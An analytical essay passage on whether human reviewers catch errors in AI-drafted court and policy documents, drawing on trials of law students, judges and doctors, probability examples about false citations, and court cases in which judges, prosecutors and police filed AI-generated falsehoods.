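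Joint liability lets a victim recover the whole sum from any of the responsible parties, who must then divide the cost among themselves. Suppose the head of the department wins $100,000, and a court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the vendor, 25% to the jurors and 15% to the AI company. If the vendor is bankrupt and each party owes only its own share, the plaintiff receives $40,000. Under joint liability, the AI company might have to pay the full $100,000, which would give it good reason to choose carefully which vendors it supplies. Hilbert would use this rule where nobody can separate the contributions. However, the plaintiff could also collect the full amount from the jurors, and the county would have to pay for an error made largely by a private company.

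Neither rule guarantees an explanation, so a third answer is to name an officer who has real power to refuse. This is close to ordinary sign-off, and supporters of sign-off could accept it, but the officer would also control the conditions of the work, including which tool the office uses, how many drafts each person reviews and whether a deadline can slip. Contracts would have to let the officer see the vendor's instructions and test results. Formal authority is not enough, since the pilots in Elish's account had plenty of it. A better sign of real power would be that the officer had sometimes sent drafts back and missed a deadline without being punished.

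The benefits office could appoint such an officer immediately. A civil grand jury would find it harder, because neither the presiding judge nor the foreperson can block a poorly documented report. The jurors could adopt a rule that no finding goes to a vote until a named juror has checked it against the original records, but that juror would still need more than two days to do the checking.

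## Can human reviewers catch AI errors?

A judge, a foreperson or an officer with the power to refuse who signs an AI draft protects the public only by noticing when the draft is wrong. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) examined the AI rules and guidelines of New York's court system and found that they treat careful human review as enough protection. For Williams, good review depends on two measurable rates: how often a reviewer accepts correct output and how often the reviewer catches incorrect output. A judge who approved every draft without reading it would accept all the correct output but catch none of the errors.

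New York's rules give no figures for either rate, and hardly anyone has measured the second in legal work. The best evidence comes from experiments with older software, a few recent trials with law students and judges, and a larger body of medical research.

### Judges and risk scores

Most of the early research was about risk scores, which use facts such as age and criminal record to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to make such estimates. Even participants who saw a score made less accurate estimates than the score alone, and they could not tell how accurate the score was. Seeing the score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones.

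People do not always defer to software. In three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The 904 participants in the second experiment followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. This pattern did not appear among the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment, which took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system. The scandal may have made officials more careful.

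Real judges often ignore risk scores or use them selectively. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of judges in Virginia, which introduced risk scores in 2002 to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison. Judges departed from the scores to be more lenient with young defendants and less lenient with Black ones, and the incarceration rate did not fall. But in Travis County, Texas, introducing scores reduced pretrial detention, as the county intended.

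Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019, in which a judge saw a software-generated risk score in some cases but not in others. Seeing the score made little difference to the judge's decisions. The team later found that it did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following it automatically would have made them worse. A low rate of agreement between a judge and software therefore does not by itself show that the judge is reviewing it poorly.

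Reviewing an AI-written draft could be easier or harder than reviewing a risk score. A score is a single prediction, and the judge still has to write the decision. A draft may contain hundreds of claims, but a reviewer can check many of them against a source immediately. Disagreeing with a draft means rewriting it, which takes more effort than accepting it.

### Debt cases in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles County Superior Court, which is also testing Learned Hand's drafting tool, helped with the most relevant trial of people reviewing a language model's legal work. Every year, debt collectors send the court up to 30,000 requests for default judgment, a ruling in the plaintiff's favour because the defendant has not responded. Research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements.

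In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as a debt that was too old, should have prevented judgment. In another 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct before judgment. The baseline for the AI tool is therefore human review that already misses many errors.

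The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether a case satisfies each requirement and quotes the evidence. It finds relevant passages and confirms that they appear in the file before writing its explanation. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly chose which students had the assistant.

The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on each requirement.

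| What the reviewer had to check | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78 | 87 | 88 |
| Balance of the debt | 86 | 94 | 95 |
| Debtor's address | 85 | 89 | 92 |
| Who has owned the debt | 88 | 92 | 93 |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to it | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Sworn declaration | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Request matches the complaint | 90 | 93 | 91 |

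Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and about 26% faster. They also caught more of the errors that would have cost a defendant money. When a creditor requested more than the complaint allowed, students alone noticed in 11 of 18 reviews, and students with the assistant noticed in 17 of 18. Students alone caught fatal defects in 8 of 11 reviews, and students with the assistant caught them in only one more.

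However, most of the improvement seems to have come from the software. Averaged across the seven requirements, the assistant alone was right about 92.7% of the time and the students using it about 93.7%, which is about 73 and 63 mistakes per 1,000 decisions. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, which would be at least 37 of the 73. To finish with 63, the students must also have introduced at least 27 mistakes of their own, mostly by overruling correct recommendations.

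On most requirements, a few students also showed automation bias by accepting a wrong recommendation in cases that students without the assistant had judged correctly. Court attorneys might do better because they have months of experience with these cases, or worse because they have less than half as much time and normally work without the checklist that the students used.

### Judges in Pakistan

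*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger trial of a language model in real courts, which randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The largest group received JudgeGPT and six lectures on using it. JudgeGPT is a chatbot that searches about 129,000 rulings and statutes and cites them in footnotes. The second group received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and the third received only the course.

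Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of participation, the increase was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per thousand resolved cases did not rise. The researchers also had a language model compare rulings that the same judge wrote before and after the training. It rated the later ruling higher about 59% of the time for judges in the first group and 42% for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's ratings about as often as they agreed with each other.

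These are good results for productivity, but they do not show that the judges caught JudgeGPT's errors. A losing party who doesn't notice an invented precedent has no reason to appeal over it, and it will take years to learn how often higher courts reverse these rulings. The writing comparison covered clarity and legal reasoning, so a well-argued ruling that contained a false fact could still have won that comparison.

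The chat records show that about a fifth of judges' prompts asked JudgeGPT for something substantial, such as the right decision, the reasoning or a complete order, with little input from the judge. Judges who had the lectures on JudgeGPT used it more for summarising and improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, where models invent more and checking takes longer. Mehmood and colleagues therefore found a way to reduce the number of errors judges have to catch, which may be easier than making judges better at catching them.

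### Doctors and the finished letter

Before signing an AI draft, a judge reads the finished text and decides whether to change it. Neither trial tested this task, but a small medical experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) comes closer. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors received 18 messages from fictional patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors.

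For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct it adequately, according to epocrates. Medical Economics reports that 19 of the 20 sent at least one reply containing an error. The experiment was small, and the doctors may have been less careful because the patients were not real. It also did not compare the AI drafts with drafts by a human assistant, which the Dutch experiments suggest people might trust just as much.

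Still, the doctors caught only about three errors in ten, while the law students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. One likely reason is that the students had to answer a specific question about each requirement, with the evidence beside it, while the doctors had to decide for themselves which sentences to question in a fluent letter. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this explanation is only plausible. But a judge reviewing a draft ruling is in much the same position as the doctors.

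### What makes review better

Source links seem to help when they lead to evidence that a person can check quickly. The students saved the most time on requirements that involved searching many pages for a date, an address or an amount. Explanations are less reliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explaining a recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong answer. It also says that people defer more to answers that are harder to check.

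The form of AI assistance also matters. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to assess, some with AI highlighting and some with a one-sentence AI summary. Highlighting cut assessment time by 30% without lowering the measured quality of the students' work, while summaries made no difference to speed or quality. Highlighting keeps readers in the original document, where they can still see passages the AI missed.

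Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

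Restrepo and colleagues warn lawyers about a situation like this opening run of correct suggestions. In their simplified model of a brief, the program produces several sound passages before its first invented case, so a lawyer who checks only the opening pages would conclude that the draft was reliable. They did not test this on lawyers, but the warning is a good reason to spread checks across the whole document.

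Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the AI's, as Quebec's optional checklist for judges encourages. Experiments have found that judges are prone to anchoring, the pull of a number or suggestion seen early, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made 199 online participants think before relying on an AI's advice, for example by deciding first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them least, so a busy court might soon stop using them.

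All of these measures take time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing an AI reply than writing one themselves. The researchers inferred this by comparing AI drafts with real replies, not by timing doctors at work. If the same is true of legal drafting, an office could save time only by checking AI drafts less than it should.

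### Omissions and bad reasoning

Reviewers can find some errors, such as an invented case or a misquotation, by looking up the sources a draft cites. Williams calls these errors of commission and contrasts them with errors of omission, such as failing to mention a binding precedent. Nothing in the draft points to the missing precedent, so Williams concludes that a reviewer can find it only by redoing the work. A New York judge has complained that AI-generated filings tend to ignore binding decisions from the state's appellate courts.

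Medical research partly supports this view. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but adds that omissions may be especially hard to identify. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, and treats that figure as optimistic. But it reports that the doctors in the experiment by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

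Williams is therefore probably too pessimistic about experts. A doctor knows that a reply about chest pain should tell the patient when to call an ambulance, and a specialist judge will notice if the leading case is missing. They don't have to redo the work, because they know what to expect. But experience would not tell a judge that page 212 of the file contains an email supporting the losing side. Someone has to read the file to find that email, and a person who uses AI to avoid reading it will miss the email.

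Errors of reasoning can survive even when a reviewer checks every source. The false finding about uninspected complaints, for example, came from blank entries in the department's log. A careful juror who followed the link from the finding to the log would see hundreds of blanks and might become more confident in the finding. The citation is real and the draft describes the log's contents accurately, but the conclusion does not follow from them. To catch the error, the juror would have to find out what a blank means, probably by asking someone in the department.

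### One hundred citations

Even the easiest errors to check can survive a careful review if there are several of them. Take an illustrative report with 100 citations, four of them false, and a reviewer who checks all 100 and has a 0.9 chance of catching each false one. If the reviewer's chance of catching one error doesn't depend on the others, the chance of catching all four is 0.9 multiplied by itself four times. The chance that at least one survives is:

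1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

To bring the chance that at least one false citation survives below 5%, the reviewer would have to catch each one about 98.7% of the time. A reviewer who caught only three in ten, as the doctors did, would let at least one through more than 99% of the time. The reviewer's misses may not be independent, since a tired reviewer could miss several in a row. That would make it somewhat more likely that the reviewer catches every false citation, but also more likely that three or four get through together.

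Now suppose the reviewer has time for only 20 citations and picks them at random. The chance that none of the false ones is in the sample is:

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 40%

If the reviewer also misses one in ten of the false citations in the sample, the chance of finding nothing wrong rises to about 45%, and the report would look clean with all four errors still in it. If the reviewer does find one, correcting it and stopping would be a mistake, because the other three are probably among the 80 unchecked citations. A sample is useful mainly for showing that a report has a problem, and the sensible response to a false citation is to check everything or send the report back.

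The figure of four in 100 is hypothetical, and the true rate varies widely by tool and task. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. It also cites a test in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, so newer models are not always more reliable with citations.

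Software can do some of the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested how well AI checkers caught them. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search for sources, caught 84.4% of the errors. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55.0%, which implies that roughly six in ten warnings were false alarms. All the models struggled with subtle errors, and restricted access to legal sources limited even the best of them.

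If GPT-5 caught the same share of false citations in the illustrative report, and its misses were independent of the human reviewer's, the chance that at least one false citation got past both checks would fall from 34% to about 6%. But people and software may well miss the same false citations, such as a real case that almost supports the claim. If GPT-5 caught only errors that the reviewer would have caught, the chance would stay at 34%. The reviewer would also have to deal with false alarms, and after dismissing five in a row, may dismiss the sixth warning without opening the case.

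### Oversight that excuses a bad system

Ben Green thinks rules requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, but that the policies still reassure the public, so agencies can adopt systems that would otherwise be unacceptable. When something goes wrong, he argues, agencies and vendors can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

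Suppose a county council would refuse to buy a tool that misreads 20 records in every 1,000, but agrees when the vendor promises that an employee will review every result. If the employee catches three in ten misreadings, the review will remove six errors per 1,000 records. The other 14 will get through, and the council will have accepted them because of the promised review.

Williams found a similar pattern in New York, where institutions that lack evidence about a tool's errors ask for training, checklists and review instead. A firm can prove it had a verification policy, but it cannot determine from that policy how much checking a particular tool needs.

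The best evidence against Green's pessimism is that people with AI often do better than people without it. Worledge and colleagues found that people with AI were faster and more accurate at a legal task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people with AI outperformed people alone but did worse than the better of the two alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a medical example in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own.

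This evidence answers only part of Green's argument. It shows that adding AI to human work can improve the result, but oversight policies rely on humans to remove an AI system's errors. In the Los Angeles trial, students working with the assistant were about five percentage points more accurate than students working alone, but only about one point more accurate than the assistant alone. A court could reasonably adopt the assistant because of the first figure, but it would mislead defendants if it told them that an attorney's review makes the assistant's mistakes harmless.

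Green would still allow human review, but an agency would have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to adopt it. The Los Angeles trial is a good start on that evidence. The court could repeat it with its own attorneys, giving them four minutes a case, and include some wrong recommendations to see how many they catch.

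## Who answered for AI errors in court documents

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued orders containing false material that their staff had produced with AI. Both judges later told Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that the drafts had reached the public docket without going through their chambers' usual review. The two cases are therefore poor evidence of how well a careful judge checks an AI draft, but they show who noticed the errors and what happened to the people responsible. More cases have since involved prosecutors, lawyers and police officers.

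### Two orders that skipped review

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion attributed invented quotations to the defendants and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. CorMedix's lawyers wrote to him about the errors on 22 July, and he withdrew the opinion the next day. Neals told Senator Chuck Grassley that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission. He had banned AI in his chambers, but only verbally. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, he now has a written policy against using AI to draft opinions or orders, and more than one level of review.

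The order by Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, contained much worse errors. Issued on 20 July 2025, it temporarily blocked House Bill 1193, a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes the errors. The order listed as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations who had never been parties to the case. It quoted four phrases, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in the law, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. It also stated, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law.

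The state's lawyers pointed out the errors within two days. Wingate took the order off the docket, replaced it with a corrected version backdated to 20 July, and refused to put the original back. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he relied on a rule that lets federal judges correct clerical mistakes and oversights, though listing 11 extra plaintiffs is harder to describe that way than misspelling a name.

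The state, a party to the case, had failed to get an explanation from Wingate in July. He gave one only after Grassley, who could not change the order, wrote to him on 6 October. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant", and he blamed "a lapse in human oversight". His chambers now gives every draft a second independent review and attaches a printed copy of each case it cites.

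The missed review explains only the errors in the first version. The corrected version, which Wingate issued after the state's warning, still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a nonexistent decision attributed to another federal appeals court. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month, but it was still in the order when the case came up on appeal more than a year later. Wingate's chambers had every reason to check each citation when preparing the corrected version, so this one error is better evidence of poor review than all the errors in the first.

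### The Fifth Circuit takes the case away

After his temporary order, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the law for longer. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. News From The States reports that in August 2026 the court's clerk told the lawyers to prepare to argue whether another judge should take over the case. On 22 October the court vacated the injunction and ordered the reassignment. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least", according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026).

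The majority gave several grounds, including the false material in the temporary order, the nonexistent case in the corrected version, and what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. The misreadings probably mattered most for the injunction, because an appeal court can vacate an injunction for legal error whether or not anyone used AI, and the invented plaintiffs and phrases had appeared in the temporary order. The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, but it wrote ten pages telling the next judge how to interpret it.

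The false material is more directly relevant to the reassignment, a power that the court calls extraordinary and rarely uses. The Fifth Circuit has two tests for reassignment. Under the stricter test, it considers whether the judge would struggle to put aside mistaken views, whether a new judge would preserve the appearance of justice, and whether the gain would justify the duplicated work. The looser test is whether an objective observer might doubt the judge's impartiality. Smith found that the case met both.

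Smith suggested that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to serve a policy agenda. An invented citation shows carelessness, but it is weak evidence of an agenda, because a language model can produce one for either side. Wingate's refusal to restore or explain the original order is a better reason to doubt that the state could have expected a fair hearing from him. One of the other two judges joined Smith's full opinion, while Catharina Haynes agreed with the outcome but joined only the final paragraph.

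The panel did not sanction Wingate. The teachers, students and organisations that had sued did not write the order, but they suffered the immediate harm because Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues. They might have lost the injunction anyway if Wingate misread the precedents, but they have also spent more than a year before a judge whose work the panel would not trust.

### A $120 million judgment in Quebec

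In a Quebec case, it is much less clear who wrote the false material. In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Superior Court decision cited nonexistent case law. *Where's the source for this?*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, National, says the decision, in a commercial fraud case, led to a judgment of more than $120 million. The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment cites fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions. Nobody has confirmed that AI produced them.

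Quebec's courts have since told judges that they may not blame an AI tool for an error. The people who have to pay this judgment won't find an explanation for it in that general rule, but they could get one from the appeal. If the citations are false, the appeal court will have to decide whether real authorities support the same result.

Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that the care home in the Quebec arbitration case won the right to a new arbitrator about eight months after the award. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* says the false sources in the award included court decisions, an academic article and an arbitral award. The fraud defendants may find it harder to get a fresh decision because an appeal court, unlike the court that reviewed the award, can itself correct the reasoning. If it did, they would owe the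 same money without learning how the false cases got into the judgment.

### Prosecutors who cited cases that did not exist

Over two months in the autumn of 2025, prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed documents containing falsehoods in four criminal cases after using AI to write or proofread them. Defence lawyers asked for sanctions, but a lower court refused. In January 2026 the California Supreme Court overturned that ruling and asked the appeal court to consider a deeper investigation. Johnson reports that in August the appeal court appointed a judge, who will consider whether to sanction District Attorney Jesse Wilson.

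Madison Maxwell, who has since left the office, oversaw three of the four cases. One concerned a petition to release a man from jail. In a sworn declaration, she says her supervisor urged prosecutors to use AI but provided no policy or training. She also says the supervisor refused to let her report the errors immediately and apologise to the court, the defence lawyers and the suspects. She mentions a heavier workload after senior staff left, and brain fog caused by high blood sugar.

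Maxwell was arguing against sanctions on herself, so she had a reason to shift blame to the office. She could also have looked up the cases she cited. But if her account is true, the more serious failure came after she discovered the mistakes, when a more senior lawyer decided not to tell the court. A fine for Maxwell alone would not address that decision. The appointed judge may be able to establish whether the senior lawyer made it, which an appeal court usually can't do from the written record.

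In England, a prosecutor's false citation remained in an internal record for more than five months. On 21 April 2026, a Senior Crown Prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a child for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written record cited a non-existent Court of Appeal decision, *R v J*, three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) sent the record to the child's lawyers on 7 October, and they discovered the false citation.

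The High Court ruled on 29 October, so the child's lawyers took about three weeks at most to expose the citation of a nonexistent case. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome.

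### The count in England and Wales

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. The Guardian reported the count on 26 November. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) summarises several of the cases. In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

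*Поліцейський з Англії попросив ШІ написати показання так, щоб суддя заплакав* (2026), an account of the same Guardian article in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, describes a junior solicitor whose quotation from a nonexistent law came from a chatbot. The insolvency judge, Mark Mullen, read the solicitor's chat history. Few people investigating these errors have had such direct evidence of their origin. Maxwell, by contrast, says she still cannot be certain which mistakes were her own.

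The most troubling English case involved an AI-generated victim personal statement rather than an invented source. These statements describe how a crime has affected the victim. A police officer made this one by uploading the victim's interview transcript to Microsoft Copilot, and the prosecution relied on it at Jerome Gibson's sentencing hearing. Gibson had pleaded guilty to four offences, including grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade, and received 44 months in prison.

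Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, quote the officer's instructions. The officer asked for a statement that would place the case in the higher harm category of the sentencing guideline and "make a judge or reader weep when reading". The statement drew on what the victim had said, so comparing its facts with the transcript might not have revealed a problem. It was deceptive because it presented wording designed to increase the sentence as the victim's own account of the harm.

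The AI statement had already been before the sentencing judge when Gibson raised it in his application for permission to appeal. On 22 September 2026, the Court of Appeal condemned the officer's method but left the sentence in place.

### Unequal consequences

The main forums that can act, and the consequences reported so far, differ by profession.

| Who was responsible | Who can act | Reported consequences |
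|---|---|---|
| US federal judges | Appeal courts, judicial councils, Congress | Questions from a senator; Wingate also lost the case to another judge |
| Prosecutors | Courts, professional regulators, employers | Possible sanctions in California; criticism in an English judgment |
| Private lawyers | Courts, professional regulators, clients | Sanctions in the US; public criticism, costs orders and referrals to regulators in England |
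| English police officers | Police employers, criminal courts | Removal from frontline duty; a criminal investigation in another reported case |

Private lawyers have faced the clearest penalties. In February 2026, eight months before its decision about Wingate, the Fifth Circuit sanctioned a Texas lawyer over a brief that contained fabricated quotations. *5th Circ. Sanctions Atty Over AI-Generated Errors In Brief* (Berg, 2026) reports that the court also rebuked her for not being more forthcoming about her use of AI. The court cited existing powers, including a rule that lets it discipline lawyers for unbecoming conduct. English courts have also used existing powers. Taylor Wessing (2026) mentions wasted costs orders, which can make lawyers pay for expenses caused by their improper or negligent conduct.

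A US lawyer's signature makes these penalties easier to justify. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a document certifies to the court that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it, as Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026) explains. Rule 11 does not apply to a judge's order. There is good reason to punish judges less readily, because the threat of a fine could influence their rulings, and an appeal can correct a bad ruling without penalising the judge.

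But the corrected ruling mostly helps the parties and does little about a judge who hides an error. The Texas lawyer's lack of candour counted against her, while Wingate's initial refusal to explain led to a new judge but no fine. His reputation has suffered, though, because the higher court publicly accused him, after 41 years on the bench, of issuing "sloppy edicts". Bovens would count such publicity as a consequence, though a less predictable one.

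The officer in the Gibson case was taken off frontline duty, and police forces in England and Wales were later told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements (Thorne, 2026, *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*). A Derbyshire officer faces a criminal investigation over claims that they used AI to fabricate evidence (Beschizza, 2026, *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence*). The available reports do not connect that investigation with the Gibson case. Severe treatment makes sense where an officer deliberately tried to influence a sentence or invented evidence, but Wingate's clerk and the CPS prosecutor seem, from the available evidence, to have been careless.

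### The value of an opponent

Most of these errors came to light because the losing side had a reason to look for them. CorMedix had lost its motion, a court had just blocked Mississippi's law, and the care home had lost its claim. The winners had less reason to question orders in their favour, although lawyers have duties of candour to the court. In the medical experiment in which doctors approved AI-drafted replies, no one stood to gain by finding the errors.

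The CPS case shows the difference most clearly. A senior colleague confirmed the decision without exposing the citation, and the child's lawyers exposed it soon after receiving the record. The lawyers may have been more thorough, but they also had a client facing prosecution and only needed to search for one case. An internal reviewer often has dozens of other files and little to gain from finding a problem in this one.

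Opponents can also make an error easy for a judge to confirm. In a Quebec case described by Lavery, an unrepresented man used AI to resist enforcement of an arbitration award. The other side filed a table listing eight false citations, and the court ordered him to pay $5,000. David Masuhara, a judge in British Columbia, told *National* about another case in which a lawyer could find only one of the cases the other side had cited. Masuhara now asks lawyers to supply the decisions themselves as well as their names. This is much the same precaution as Wingate's printed cases, since lawyers can't supply or print a decision that doesn't exist.

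Opponents can only check documents they have. The Fifth Circuit could examine Wingate's original order because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and Smith wrote that the court was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky". Wingate had removed the order from public view, so if the state had not kept a copy, the appeal court could have been unable to examine the order's worst errors. The child's lawyers likewise could not check the CPS record until it was disclosed.

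Checking for invented cases also costs money. A lawyer who spends three hours on it has to charge someone for the time, and a costs order may not cover the full bill. Brett Dixon, the president of the Law Society, complained that AI can turn three pages of a lawyer's own thinking into 60 disorganised ones, all of which the court has to read. A person without a lawyer may not know how to search a legal database. If a judge's AI-drafted order relied on a false citation and wrongly evicted an unrepresented tenant, the landlord's lawyer might notice the citation, but the tenant, who would benefit from finding it, probably would not.

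Even well-resourced opponents are less likely to catch errors that leave no obvious trace. Gibson's lawyers could object to the statement once they knew how the officer had made it, but its emotional wording was much like what a distressed victim might say. A misleading summary of real evidence would also be harder to expose than *R v J*.

### How many errors nobody found

The reported cases cannot tell us how often AI damages court documents. Suppose people file or issue *n* documents containing AI-generated text, a share *e* of them contains a serious error, and someone publicly identifies a share *d* of those errors. The number of known cases is then:

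k = n × e × d

Only the bad documents that came to light can be counted. If each of the Bureau's 25 cases involved one bad document and half of all bad documents came to light, the total would be 50. If only 5% came to light, it would be 500. The Bureau searched published judgments, so it would miss errors in cases that settled, in unpublished rulings and in orders that no one challenged. The survey of US federal judges does not give the total either, because it did not count documents.

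*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 cases by late October, but it covers the whole UK and includes suspected as well as confirmed cases. The difference between the two figures therefore does not show that either source had missed 75 cases.

National's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) gives a more detailed count for Canada, with 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. Courts flagged them in seven decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in the first 103 days of 2026, a pace of about 180 a year. The increase could reflect wider use of AI, less checking by users or more suspicious judges, and the figures cannot separate these. Courts found or presumed that AI had produced the citations in 102 of the 138 decisions. Its role is less certain in the other 36.

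People without lawyers submitted the fictitious cases in 82% of the Canadian decisions. This does not mean that lawyers or judges rarely make such errors. A trained lawyer's false citation may look more plausible, and courts may trust it more. Masuhara says he is more confident that trained counsel will verify their sources. That is reasonable, but it could make him less likely to catch a lawyer's mistake.

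Published opinions also over-represent certain kinds of harm. Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, reviewed 559 US federal opinions involving AI and compared them with a database of reported AI incidents. They found that the harms in the two sources differed greatly, partly because a harm reaches a court only if someone can turn it into a legal claim. Their search also required the term "artificial intelligence" within an opinion's first ten pages, so it would miss an opinion that corrected a false citation without mentioning AI.

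Invented cases are probably overrepresented among known AI errors in court documents, because anyone can show that a case does not exist. Philip Sales, a judge on the UK Supreme Court, has warned that the greater danger is that people will gradually lose the ability to notice a machine's errors. If that happened, there could be fewer reported errors but more bad rulings.

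## Who answered for AI errors in policy reports

Most of the known AI errors in court documents came to light because a losing party's lawyer looked for them. Policy reports rarely have a losing party to look for errors. In Deloitte Australia's review of automated welfare penalties, an uninvolved academic noticed citations to books that did not exist.

### The A$440,000 review

Unemployed Australians must meet conditions, such as attending appointments, to keep their benefits. The Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules and software, penalises those who don't, often by suspending their payments. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to examine whether the software followed the law. Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a longer Final Report dated 4 July. DEWR published the review on 14 August, according to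 a department statement in Region, a Canberra news site.

The department had looked at the footnotes before that. On 1 July, an official emailed Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues", including broken links in 11 footnotes, according to emails released under freedom of information law (DEWR, 2025). Most of the links had a stray space in the address, but three led to missing pages. Under the timetable, the department had until the next evening to comment, and Deloitte had one more day to make changes. In the email, the official treated the links as a formatting problem and did not ask whether the sources existed.

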